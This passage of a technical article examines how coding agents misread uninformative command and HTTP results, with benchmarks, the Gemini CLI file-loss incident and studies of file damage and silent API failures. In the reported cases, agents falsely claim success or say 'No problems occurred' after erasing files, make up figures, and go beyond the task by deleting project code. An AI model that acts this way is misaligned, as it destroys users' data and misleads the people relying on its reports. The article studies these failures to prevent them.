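None of the public tasks with recurring waits had a confirmation question before the requested action, so they couldn't show how agents handle one. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote Tripwire, a benchmark of 25 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair have the same instructions and the same hidden check of the final state. They differ in one detail, which makes a necessary command prompt for an answer only in the "trap" version. In one pair, the trap makes `rm` behave like `rm -i`.

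Another pair involves a script that updates a database. In the trap version, the script includes a prompt about whether to rebuild the database, which would erase the existing rows. When run with its input closed, the script dropped the database and returned zero. The agent then told the user that the rows "are still present".

The researchers' remedy is Receipt, a program that wraps each shell command. It keeps the command's input open, so that the program waits instead of falling back on a default. Ten times a second, it checks what each thread (a strand of a running program) is doing. A thread *t* becomes a candidate for waiting on the agent when

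$$s_t \in S_{\text{in}} \;\land\; D_t \cap C \neq \varnothing \;\land\; D_t \cap F = \varnothing$$

Here $s_t$ is the thread's request to the operating system, and $S_{\text{in}}$ is the set of requests that wait for input. $D_t$ is the set of channels the thread is waiting on. $C$ contains the inputs that Receipt controls, and $F$ contains channels that somebody else might still fill, such as a network connection. In other words, the thread is waiting for something that has to come through Receipt.

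If this lasts for a second with no output and almost no computation, Receipt normally interrupts the command and sends the agent a short report. The report names the program, gives its last line of output as the question, indicates whether Receipt stopped the program, and marks anything the command did earlier as unverified. The agent then decides what to do next, and might run the command again with an answer.

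Receipt reported 102 of the 120 Litmus invocations that wait at a terminal, or 85%. It raised no false alarms on 119 other commands, which included long computations and network waits. A simple rule that ended any command after a second of silence stopped 82 of those 119, so silence is evidently a poor sign that a program is stuck.

### How much the report helped

The main test used mini-SWE-agent with five models and 15 of the Tripwire pairs. Each model attempted each task three times, so every row below covers 225 trap runs. A false success is a run in which the agent claimed it had completed the task but the hidden check failed.

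| How the harness ran commands | Tasks completed | False successes | Median time | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input closed | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 |
| Plain terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 |
| Receipt without its report | 162 | 20 | 66 s | 7.8 |
| Receipt | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 |

False successes fell from 34 to 9, a drop of 73.5%. In the third row, the researchers used the same detector and interruption rule, but gave the agent only the output so far and a one-line notice of the interruption. False successes still fell to 20, so more than half of the improvement came without the full report.

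The report still seems to have helped. The last two rows also differ in how the harness connected the program's output, so the researchers repeated the comparison with identical connections. The report then cut false successes from 20 to 8 and raised completed tasks from 161 to 174. Most of the drop in false successes came from two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, whose combined total fell from 15 to 5. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had no false successes with or without the report.

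Results from three more models weaken the case for the full report. Yang and colleagues ran these models to see how the input connection affects rankings, and left them out of the headline totals. Together, the models had 33 false successes with closed input, 6 with the bare notice and 9 with the full report. They completed 102 tasks with the notice and 94 with the report. These runs didn't have matched connections, and the numbers are small. Even so, the evidence for keeping a program from falling back on a default is much stronger than the evidence for describing the program's question in detail.

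Receipt used 24.4% fewer tokens than a plain terminal, where agents wait, retry and investigate, but roughly 80% more than closed input, which most of the harnesses use when no terminal is attached. Some of those extra tokens are probably worthwhile, since an agent that wrongly believes it has finished uses fewer tokens only because it stops working.

All five models date from 2024, and current agents are far more capable. They may more often add the options that suppress a question, or notice that a file they tried to delete is still there. The 34 false successes are therefore a poor guide to how often today's agents would be fooled. The Litmus results should stay accurate for longer, because `rm -i` with closed input leaves the files in place whichever model runs it.

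The researchers told Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to verify the goal before finishing, but this made little difference. With closed input, its completed tasks rose from 33 to 35 out of 45, and its false successes fell from 6 to 5.

A terminal that stays open can fail in a different way, because a command queued in advance can answer a question the agent hasn't seen. Terminus 2 lets the agent queue several lines of typing at once, and in the database task the agent had queued a `cd` command to follow the script. When the script asked its question, the harness typed the `cd` as the answer, and the script rebuilt the database. Receipt holds back queued typing until the agent has seen the question. The agent completed all 25 trap tasks with Receipt, 20 with the bare notice and 17 in ordinary Terminus 2, though this was one run per task with one model.

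Receipt reports what a program is waiting for, but not what it has changed. It would not have caught the `cd` that had no effect or the test command that ran no tests, because neither waited for input.

### Commands that outlive their reports

Agents also run commands in the background and then have to rely on the harness to know which are still running. In the work logs of six developers, Yang and colleagues found 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still running. The agents had reason to check, because a background process can die without their knowing. In a test of Claude Code on Windows, a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) launched a 150-second program in the harness's background mode. The program died within six seconds, when the sub-agent finished, and the agent received no notice.

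A tool can also report success when its action has failed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success in all five of their runs while the process kept running. Codex CLI did stop the task, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool.

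## How can a move or copy succeed and still lose files?

A move command can work exactly as its manual describes, correctly return zero, and still destroy a user's file. This happens when the command does something different from what the agent expected and the result doesn't show the difference.

### One command, three meanings

On a Unix-like system, `mv a.txt project` moves the file into `project` if a folder of that name exists. If nothing of that name exists, the command renames the file to `project`. If `project` is another file, the command replaces that file with `a.txt`. GNU's official *mv* manual lists one form for renaming a single item and another for moving items into a folder. The two forms look identical when only two names are given, so `mv` checks the disk to determine which one applies.

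The destination has a similar effect on `cp -r`, which copies a folder and its contents, and on `move` in the Windows Command Prompt.

| If `project`... | `mv a.txt project` | `cp -r reports project` | Windows `move a.txt project` |
|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't exist | renames the file to `project` | makes `project` a copy of `reports` | renames the file to `project` |
| is a folder | puts the file inside | puts the copy at `project/reports` | puts the file inside |
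| is a file | replaces it | stops with an error | asks first, except in a batch script |
| Text after success | none | none | "1 file(s) moved." |
| Exit status after success | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Windows column draws on several guides because Microsoft's page explains when `move` asks before overwriting, but not what it does if the target is missing. tldr's *move*, a short community guide, covers that case, and Ribbit's *move* shows the count that the command prints. That is more than `mv` prints, but the count is the same whether the file was moved into a folder or renamed.

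By default, GNU `mv` prompts for confirmation before replacing a file only if the file is write-protected and the command's input is a terminal. Most harnesses close the input when they run unattended, so their agents would rarely see this prompt.

Running `cp -r` twice can leave a stale backup. Suppose an agent runs `cp -r reports backup` when `backup` doesn't exist, edits the reports, and runs the same command again to update the copy. The second time, `backup` exists, so the new copy goes to `backup/reports` and the old versions stay at the top of `backup`. Both commands print nothing and return zero. If the agent later restores the reports from the top of `backup`, it will undo its own edits.

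### Two files, one name

Now suppose an agent has two files, `a.txt` and `b.txt`, and wrongly believes that a folder called `project` exists. It runs:

```
mv a.txt project
mv b.txt project
```

The first command renames `a.txt` to `project`. The second replaces that file with `b.txt`. The only file left is `project`, with the contents of `b.txt`. Both commands return zero and print nothing, just as they would have if both files had gone into a folder.

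The agent can't undo this by reversing the moves. `mv project b.txt` brings back the second file, but the first no longer has a name on the disk. A plain `ls` may not reveal the problem, since it prints `project` whether that is a file or a folder.

This loss happens only when the files are moved one at a time. `mv a.txt b.txt project` would have failed with an error, because `mv` accepts several sources only if the destination is a folder. An agent that moves files in separate calls or in a loop doesn't get that error, and a loop over a hundred files would leave only the last one.

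Small changes to the commands make a large difference:

| Form of the two commands | What the agent sees | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| `mv a.txt project` | nothing, status 0 twice | b's content only |
| `mv a.txt project/` | two errors | both files, untouched |
| `mv -t project a.txt` | two errors | both files, untouched |
| `mv -v a.txt project` | `renamed 'a.txt' -> 'project'`, then the same for `b.txt` | b's content only |
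| `mv --backup a.txt project` | nothing, status 0 twice | b's content in `project`, a's in `project~` |

A trailing slash marks the destination as a folder, so if that folder doesn't exist, `mv` fails instead of renaming an ordinary file to that name. Windows behaves similarly. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, a commenter who tried it got an error saying the system could not find the path, followed by "0 file(s) moved." The slash offers less protection when moving a folder, because on Linux `mv drafts project/` renames `drafts` to `project` if that name is free. The `-t` option is stricter and fails unless `project` is an existing folder.

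The `-v` option exposes the mistake before any file is lost, but it doesn't prevent the loss. If `project` had been a folder, the first line would have ended in `project/a.txt`. An agent that notices the shorter name can stop before the second move, while both files still exist. The second line doesn't reveal the overwriting, because it would read the same if nothing named `project` had existed.

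Backups can also be overwritten. According to GNU's man page, the default method makes simple backups unless numbered ones already exist. Moving a third file to `project` would therefore replace a's content in `project~` with b's. `--backup=numbered` keeps both.

### An option that changed its answer

The `-n` ("no clobber") option prevents `mv` and `cp` from overwriting existing files. In the two-file example, `mv -n` would rename `a.txt` to `project` and leave `b.txt` where it was, so no content would be lost. Whether the agent learns that the second move didn't happen depends on which version of the GNU commands is installed.

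| GNU version | Exit status when `-n` skips a file | Message |
|---|---|---|
| before 9.2 | 0 | none |
| 9.2 (2023) | 1 | none |
| after a change in April 2023 | 1 | `not replacing 'project'` |
| after a change in 2024 | 0 | none |

A user complained about the original behaviour on a GNU mailing list in 2013 and asked for a variant that would return an error. Someone replied that FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, also returned zero, and that a change might break existing scripts. Ten years later, the programmer Mike Frysinger wrote to GNU (2023) about having written scripts that ran `cp -n` and wrongly treated a zero status as proof that the destination had been free.

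Version 9.2 treated a skipped file as a failure, which broke scripts. In the GNU bug report *cp --no-clobber behavior has changed* (2023), a developer described a build script for Gentoo, a version of Linux, that had stopped working. Brady (2023), in *cp -n*, then proposed an error message to go with the new exit status, partly because the option's long-standing behaviour had changed. Brady (2024), in *cp --no-clobber behavior has changed*, restored the zero exit status, with no message, and marked the option as deprecated, citing differences between platforms. GNU's release notes confirm the return to silent skipping.

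Brady's patches also added `--update=none-fail`, which leaves existing files alone, prints a message for each one it skips, and returns an error. This is probably the right option for an agent whose system is recent enough to have it.

GNU's manual page for `mv` contradicts itself about whether `-n` fails when it skips a file. The entry for `-n` still says it fails silently, but the entry for `--update=none` says `-n` skips files without failing. This is probably because the 2024 patch rewrote the description of `-n` for `cp` but not the one for `mv`.

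The silent version can still contribute to a loss. If `cp -n b.txt project` skips the copy but returns exit status 0, an agent may delete `b.txt`, believing this is safe because it has a copy, and lose the content.

### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Gupta asked it to rename its working folder and move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project", but the files disappeared.

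The case is number 1178 in a public catalogue, as the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. That entry relies on one news report, WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), which in turn retells Gupta's own post. The sources therefore amount to a single witness, plus a session transcript that Gupta published and that readers on Hacker News examined. Put together, they give this sequence:

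| Step | What the accounts report | What is inferred or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the working folder | The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in | |
| Create the new folder | It ran `mkdir` for a folder one level up | That `mkdir` failed, and that it failed silently |
| Move the files | It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, after which only subfolders remained | Where the files went |
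| Move the subfolders | It tried to move them individually | Whether they reached the same place |
| Gupta looks for the files | There was no new folder on the desktop, and the old one was empty | |
| Undo | The agent tried to move files back from a folder it couldn't find | |

The agent then gave up and wrote a confession. It said the "mkdir command to create the destination folder likely failed silently", which has become the usual explanation of the incident. It also said it had misread its later move commands as successful.

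The agent wrote "likely" after the event, when it had no evidence about what `mkdir` had done beyond the text it already had. A program that can't create a folder normally prints an error. If `mkdir` failed and no error appeared, either the command was unusual or the harness didn't pass on what it printed. One reader guessed that Gemini CLI's restrictions had blocked a folder outside the working directory.

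In the post, Gupta explained the loss much like the two-file example. The destination folder didn't exist, so Windows renamed each file in turn to "anuraag_xyz project", and each one overwrote the last. Gupta admitted to having "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and to writing the analysis with the help of AI.

Readers found several problems with it:

- Gupta cited Microsoft's page for the renaming behaviour, but the page doesn't describe it. The behaviour is real for a single file, as Computer Hope's *Move command* and tldr both show. The command in question used a wildcard, however.
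- According to one reader, a wildcard move to a missing folder stops with "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another claimed that Windows creates the folder in that case. They can't both be right about the same version of the command.
- If the files had overwritten each other, one file called "anuraag_xyz project" should have been left. A reader who went through the output found no sign of it.
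- Windows asks before overwriting unless a batch script is running. The agent's commands may have run that way, but nobody established it.

The subfolders add to the third problem. According to tldr, moving a folder to a name that doesn't exist renames the folder. If the name "anuraag_xyz project" was unused and the agent used the same destination for the subfolders, the first one it moved successfully should have been renamed "anuraag_xyz project", and Gupta would presumably have found it.

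None of these accounts fits everything Gupta reported. If the wildcard move had stopped with an error, the files would still have been in the old folder, and if Windows had created the new folder, they would have been in it. Gupta's own account depends on a leftover file that nobody saw. It also isn't certain which shell ran the move. The incident database links to a "full powershell conversation", and in PowerShell, a different Windows shell, `move` is another name for the Move-Item command. But the harness may not have run its commands in the same program Gupta typed in.

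The incident does support the narrower claim that the agent assumed the new folder existed and emptied the old one without first checking. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta's analysis blamed the missing check after `mkdir`, and this criticism holds whichever account of the loss is right. But the incident is weak evidence that `mkdir` returned an uninformative result, because the main source for that claim is the agent's own guess.

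During its later search, the agent wrote that security constraints kept it from looking outside the working directory, yet it had sent the files to a path outside that directory. The exact restrictions are unclear, but an agent that can write to places it can't read has no good way to check what its moves did.

### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Gupta's case is one of many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, covering 13 harnesses and dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking permission.) Of these reports, 205 were issues on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers removed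 duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The figures on damage come from the 207 reports in the first two groups.

Overwrites and similar writes made up 44% of the cases, deletions 39%, and leaked secrets 17%. Some of these writes cut files to zero bytes or replaced real content with placeholders. Of the cases whose reports showed whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved some permanent loss.

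In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In one of these, it claimed that "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Agents recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and the researchers described them as lying in the remaining 11%. The first and last groups seem hard to tell apart. One agent described as lying claimed to have fixed all the bugs when it had fixed none, but it may have believed its claim.

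The 68% figure is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' interpretation that agents often can't see what their commands do to files, but it doesn't show how often the tool's result was to blame. An agent that deletes a folder because it misunderstood the task may get an accurate result and see no problem. The researchers found that the model pursued the wrong goal in 76 of the 290 reports and went beyond the task in 50. In one of those 50, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Incorrect use of a tool, the category closest to the two-file example, accounted for 27 reports, or about 9%. In one of them, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell interprets an unquoted `~` as that folder.

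The reports are also self-selected. People post about dramatic losses, and rarely about a file that an agent overwrote, noticed and restored a minute later. This makes agents look less aware than they are. But nobody posts about damage that neither the agent nor the user noticed, which makes agents look more aware. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. Among users whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, but because of the same self-selection, this is probably weak evidence about users in general.

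The study also can't give a rate of damage per session, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Gemini in 32, but this doesn't show which is more dangerous, because we don't know how many people used each.

### A filesystem that keeps the old version

Zhong and colleagues argue that neither agents nor harnesses can reliably predict what a command will do to files from its text. Every change passes through the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and names files, so changes can be detected there without predicting them. They built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the user's real files.

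YoloFS holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user commits them. It normally takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS can also block access to sensitive files until the user decides whether to allow it, since reading a password can't be undone.

It keeps a journal, in which each renaming has an entry with four parts: the old name, the new name, what was stored under the old name, and what was stored under the new one. For the two-file example, the format gives:

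```
R  a.txt  project  a.txt  ∅
R  b.txt  project  b.txt  a.txt
```

The ∅ means that nothing was named `project` before the first move. If `project` had been a folder, the new names would have been `project/a.txt` and `project/b.txt`. The last item in the second line shows that the move replaced the content of `a.txt`. Two calls that look identical in the shell leave different entries here. The original `a.txt` stays on the real disk until the user commits, so the loss isn't yet permanent.

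Many developers already rely on git for this, and several readers of Gupta's post recommended it. But git can restore only what someone has committed. It doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete git's own records.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but YoloFS still held them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was 99%, the same as without YoloFS, and users had to step in less often.

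These results are encouraging, though the test had only 11 tasks and was designed by the people who built the system. The 3 misses suggest that a full list of changes doesn't help an agent that has misunderstood what the user wanted. In those cases the protection depends on the user reading the list before committing, and users who have stopped reading approval requests may not read the list either. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's machine, so it can't hold back an agent's changes to records on someone else's server.

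## What does “200 OK” leave out when an agent writes to a service?

An agent can check the disk after changing a file, but when it changes a record on somebody else's server, it can see only what the service exposes, starting with the response to the write. HTTP lets a service include a lot of useful information in that response but requires very little.

### What the success codes promise

Every HTTP request has a method, which indicates the kind of action the client wants. GET reads a record. POST submits data for the service to process, often to create a record. PUT creates a record at a given address or replaces the one already there, PATCH changes part of a record, and DELETE removes a record.

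Four success codes matter most after a write:

| Code | Meaning after a write | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The request succeeded | Which values the service stored |
| 201 Created | The service created something new | Whether it matches the request |
| 202 Accepted | The service received the request but hasn't acted on it yet | Whether it ever will |
| 204 No Content | The request succeeded, and the response has no body | Which values the service stored |

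*HTTP response status codes*, in MDN's reference guide for web developers, describes 202 as "noncommittal" because HTTP has no way to send the outcome later. The service might even reject the job when it tries to process it. According to *2××*, a guide to the success codes, a 202 response should point to a place where the client can check progress.

After a PUT, the status code can show whether the record already existed, which `mkdir -p` doesn't reveal. The HTTP standard requires 201 if the request created a record, and 200 or 204 if it replaced one, so an agent that sees 201 can conclude that it didn't overwrite anything. For a DELETE, the 2014 edition of the standard, quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015), recommends 202 if the deletion will probably happen later, 204 if it has happened, and 200 if it has happened and the body describes the result. But if a tool reports every code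 beginning with 2 as "success", the agent can't see these differences.

Under the HTTP standard, a successful PUT implies only that the server achieved what the client intended at the time it processed the request. The server may have converted the content to fit its own rules before storing it.

### Asking for the changed record

A 200 response to a write doesn't have to contain the record. Under the HTTP standard, the body is supposed to describe the status of the action for PUT and DELETE, and either the status or the results for POST.

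A client can ask for more. Snell (2014), in *Prefer Header for HTTP*, defined a line that a client can add to its request to state a preference. With `return=minimal`, the client asks for as little as possible, typically a 204. With `return=representation`, it asks for the current state of the record. In one of Snell's examples, a client sends:

```
PATCH /item/123
Prefer: return=representation
```

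The request removes the vowels from a stored alphabet. The response has status 200 and contains the new text, `BCDFGHJKLMNPQRSTVWXYZ`, so the client can see the edit without sending a separate GET. Snell wanted to avoid that extra request, but including the new text would also help an agent that might not have thought to send one.

The server may ignore the preference, and it mustn't return an error just because it doesn't recognise one. It can add a `Preference-Applied` header to show that it complied. This helps because a client can't always tell from the body alone whether it shows the stored record. Another preference, `handling=strict`, asks the server to reject a faulty request even if it could work around the fault.

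Support for the `Prefer` header seems patchy. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues web services, lists 29 providers that declare it, and describes it as most valuable for a different purpose, starting slow jobs. The model usually can't set the header, because the tool's code writes the request.

### Two replies from one real service

In Plone, a system for managing website content, a 200 response to a POST contains something "describing or containing the result of the action", according to Plone's *HTTP Status Codes*. A successful DELETE usually returns 204 and no content.

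Suppose an agent deletes a page and gets a 204 response. It can conclude that the server processed the deletion, but not that the page was the one the user meant. If the agent got the address slightly wrong and another page was there, the response would look the same.

Suppose the agent creates a page with a POST and the response contains the new page. The agent can compare the page's title, address and text with what it requested. If the service changed the address because another page already had it, the agent can give the user the right link. But Plone's wording would also cover a response that only describes the result, such as "page created", and that description could just repeat the request. Even a complete record is good evidence only if the service read it from storage after the change.

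### Six requests that look successful

The following requests go to an imaginary service that keeps customer records. It returns 202 for the merge and 200 for everything else.

| Request | What the service does | Would returning the stored data show the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| `PATCH /customers/42` with `{"phnoe": "555-0199"}` | ignores the misspelt field | yes, the old number is still there |
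| `PATCH /customers/42` with a note of 400 characters | keeps the first 255 | yes, if the agent compares the notes |
| `POST /customers/update` for everyone whose email is `ana@exmaple.com` | finds nobody | yes, as an empty list |
| `POST /customers/42/merge` with another customer's number | puts the merge in a queue | no, the merge may still happen |
| `POST /invoices` with an amount of −50 | refuses, and puts an error in the body | there is no invoice to return |
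| `POST /contacts/import` with 50 contacts | saves 47 | only if it lists all the contacts |

Ignoring unknown fields lets an older server accept requests from a newer client, but it also means that misspelling a field's name has the same effect as leaving the field out. The mistake is harder to notice when the request also contains a correct field. If the agent sends a new email address and a new "phnoe" together, the service can truthfully report that it updated the record, even though the phone number hasn't changed.

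Changing a value before storing it is often harmless, as when a service removes the spaces from a phone number. The HTTP standard explicitly allows it. If a client sends an image to an address that holds only web pages, the server may convert the image, change the type of content the address holds, or refuse the request. But a change causes trouble when it removes something the user needed. For example, if a service cuts off the last sentence of a note, that sentence might say not to call the customer at work.

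The third request returns 200 because databases don't normally treat an update that matches no rows as an error. The database reports that it changed zero rows, and the service's code determines whether that counts as a failure. If the update's condition is too broad, the service could also return 200 after giving 4,000 customers Ana's phone number.

HTTP doesn't require services to respond this way. Fielding and colleagues define 404 for a record the server can't find, 400 for a request it considers faulty, and 409 for a request that conflicts with the record's current state. A 404 suits a request whose address names a single record, such as `/customers/42`, better than one with a search condition, where finding no matches may be a valid result.

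The queued merge is the only one of the six in which the status code contains a warning. If the tool reduces 202 to "success", the agent will think the merge is finished. If it then looks at the records and finds two separate customers, it may start a second merge. The FHIR Bulk Data standard, which covers large transfers of patient records in American health care, has a better arrangement. As API Evangelist describes it, the client asks for the job to run in the background, and the service returns an address to check and controls how often the client should check it.

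Some services return a success status code with an error in the body. ErrorLookup's *HTTP 200 OK*, an unsigned reference page, calls this a "widespread antipattern" but gives no figures. Programs that check only the status miss the error. A model might notice it if it receives the body, but the tool between the model and the service may check only the status and return "invoice created".

The import fails in a different way, because one status code covers fifty outcomes. If an agent looks up one imported contact and finds it, the agent still knows little about the other 49. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests agents on simulated services, and its failures include partial success under a 200. In its invoice task, a row can exist but lack some of the required fields, so even a single record can be partly complete.

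### Four queries and 160,884 people

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often live services do this kind of thing by sending deliberately altered requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested tools for stopping background tasks.) All the requests were queries, which read data without changing it, so the results are only indirect evidence about writes.

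Four of their calls went to a service that searches for people by seniority and company size. All four returned 200 with no error:

| `seniority` | `employees_range` | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

This service uses `vp` for vice presidents and a comma for ranges, so only the first call ran the intended search. In the second, the service didn't recognise `vice_president` and found nobody, which makes it look as though companies of that size have no vice presidents. In the third, the hyphen apparently made the service ignore the range, since it found exactly as many people as when the range was missing. Li and colleagues consider this the more dangerous mistake. A careful reader may be suspicious of an empty result but probably won't question a long list of plausible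 people.

Their method generalises this comparison. For each parameter (a named setting in the request), they made a basic call without it, a call with a valid value, and a call with an altered value, such as a synonym or a different date format. They then compared the number of results and the first five rows:

- If the service or the gateway in front of it rejected the altered value, they counted an honest error.
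- If the altered value gave the same results as the valid one, the service had understood it.
- If only the altered value gave no results, they counted a silent empty result.
- If the altered value gave the same results as leaving the parameter out, the service had dropped it.
- Any other result meant that the service had interpreted the value as something else.

The method couldn't use a parameter whose valid value made no difference to the results. The service may always ignore some of these parameters, so the method probably misses some silent failures.

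The researchers scored 219 altered calls on 71 parameters and set aside those the service had understood. When the tool's schema formally specified the allowed values or format, all 111 altered calls produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a sentence of the description, 44 of 61 calls (72%) failed silently.

This contrast is weak evidence that vendors who write formal lists of valid values run services that give more accurate responses. The researchers reached every service through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one gateway, and Monid checks each request against the schema before forwarding it. That check caused 110 of the 111 errors, so those requests never reached the vendors. The result is good evidence that a program can catch bad values if it has a formal list of good ones.

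The researchers altered the values on purpose and used only services that cost two cents or less per call, so the 72% isn't a failure rate for ordinary traffic either. In their breakdown by vendor, which has somewhat higher totals than the headline figures, three vendors account for more than half of the silent failures. The researchers disclose their affiliation with Monid, a gateway company, and point out that the findings are unflattering to its suppliers. But Monid presumably welcomes a finding that a gateway's checks catch errors.

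Rules that a program can check seem to be uncommon. In 2,501 public descriptions of web services, only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had such a rule. Many of the others, such as a person's name, probably don't need one, but 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule in prose but not in the schema.

### What agents made of the empty results

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary questions, such as how many people work in engineering at US companies. One service had a department field that accepted eighteen values, but its description gave only one example, "executive". In all 88 scored attempts, the models chose a value the service didn't recognise. When the researchers added the full list to the schema, the models made this mistake in none of 89. Models also did well when the description listed the values in a sentence, so they seem able to follow such rules when the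 schema or description states them.

In 94 full runs, the agent ended up with an empty result. It tried another value in only 11 of them and never found the right one. When searching for information security staff, for example, agents tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service files these people under "it". One agent removed the filter and got 42,619,384 people.

In 41% of the runs, the agent's final answer said that no such people existed, and in 28% it said so without any caveat. In 12%, the agent made up a figure. Most answers hedged, which is better than a false claim, but the user then has to work out what went wrong with even less information than the agent had.

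### What about writes?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for writes to live services, perhaps because the experiment is much harder to run. Unlike a malformed query, a malformed write to a commercial service might create a false record, email a stranger or charge a card.

The closest evidence is a small side test in which Li and colleagues sent five services a parameter that wasn't in the schema. One rejected it and four ignored it. This is essentially the "phnoe" mistake, but the test again used queries rather than writes. In the original AppWorld runs that Pakhomov and colleagues examined, every write that reported success had taken effect, but AppWorld's simulated apps are probably tidier than real services.

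It is hard to say whether the rate for writes would be higher or lower. Services have more reason to be strict about data they are going to keep, but an agent would find a silent failure harder to notice in a write. A search returns a count and some rows, and an agent might wonder about a count of zero, whereas a failed write may return the same 200 as a successful one.

### The response that never arrives

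An agent can also make the opposite mistake and believe that a write failed when it succeeded. Suppose it wants to send customer 42 an invoice for $50:

1. The agent calls a tool, which sends `POST /invoices`.
2. The service saves the invoice.
3. The connection drops before the response arrives.
4. The tool reports a timeout.
5. The agent concludes that the invoice wasn't created and calls the tool again.

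The customer now has two invoices. The timeout message was accurate, since no response had arrived, but the agent would have received the same message if the request had never reached the service. The timeout is an uninformative result that looks like a failure instead of a success.

An idempotent request is safe to repeat because making it several times has the same intended effect as making it once. The HTTP standard defines PUT and DELETE as idempotent, but not POST. In MDN's example, each repeated `POST /add_row` adds another row. Under the standard, clients should not automatically repeat a non-idempotent request unless they know that repeating it is safe or can tell that the first attempt never took effect.

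An agent may not have the information to follow this advice. It sees a tool called `create_invoice` but not the HTTP method, which is hidden in the tool's code. Even the method isn't a guarantee, because developers can break the convention, as MDN warns. The agent can also misread the response when it safely repeats a request. The first DELETE will probably return 200 and the second 404, so an agent that never received the first response might tell the user that the record didn't exist.

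### One key for every attempt

An idempotency key makes it safe to repeat a request that isn't naturally idempotent. The key is an identifier that the client sends with every attempt at the same action. The service records the keys it has handled, and if it receives a key again, it doesn't repeat the action.

Suppose the tool attaches the key `inv-7f3a` to the request for an invoice, gets a timeout, and tries again with the same key:

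| What happened to the first attempt | What the service does with the second | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | saves the invoice and the key | the service created invoice 981 |
| It arrived, but the response got lost | finds the key and creates nothing | the service created invoice 981 |

The same next step is safe in both cases, so the tool doesn't have to determine which one happened. This is the second of the two remedies Wang proposed for histories that look identical. If the service also saved its original response and sends it again, as in the table, the key both prevents a duplicate and corrects the agent's false belief. A service that returned only an error such as "duplicate request" would protect the customer but might leave the agent confused.

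The key works only if the service supports it and saves the key and the invoice in a single step. If the service saved the invoice first and crashed before saving the key, the next attempt would create a second invoice. The service also has to remember the key for longer than the client keeps trying.

Somebody also has to choose the key. In *Verified Tool Calls*, a wrapper around the tool calculates it as

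$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent}, \text{action type}, \text{payload}, \text{time bucket})$$

A hash function turns its input into a short code, and the same input always gives the same code. The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is presumably the time rounded to some interval. Computing the key this way means the model doesn't have to keep track of it, but the method can fail in two opposite ways.

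If the wrapper retries the request, the payload stays the same. But if the model receives the timeout and writes the request again, it may change "Invoice for March" to "March invoice", which changes the key and causes the service to create a duplicate. The service also creates a duplicate if the retry falls in a later time bucket and the wrapper recalculates the key.

Suppose the user wants two identical $50 invoices. If the agent requests both within the same interval, they get the same key. The service creates one invoice but returns two success messages, so the protection against duplicates leads the agent to believe falsely that it created two. Using a new random key for each intended invoice avoids this, but the tool usually can't determine from the request whether a second call is a retry or a new invoice, so that has to be decided some other way.

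When a service doesn't support keys, the tool can check for the invoice before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls* treats this as weaker protection because two overlapping attempts can still create a duplicate.

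## How much of agents' false reporting comes from the tool's answer?

An agent may falsely tell a user that it has created a folder because the tool returned an uninformative result, because the agent ignored a clear error, or because the agent never called the tool. A more informative result could prevent only the first kind of false report.

Researchers can separate the effect of the tool's result from the effect of the model's handling of it by changing one thing at a time. If the same model makes fewer false reports when the result is clearer, the original result contributed to the errors. If a different model or prompt leads to fewer false reports from the same results, the original model's handling of them contributed too. The percentages of errors prevented by each change can add up to more than 100%, because either change might have prevented the same error. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool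 Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of tools, argues that a silent failure belongs to the whole chain from agent to tool, and that the tool alone isn't always the source.

### An account balance that never arrives

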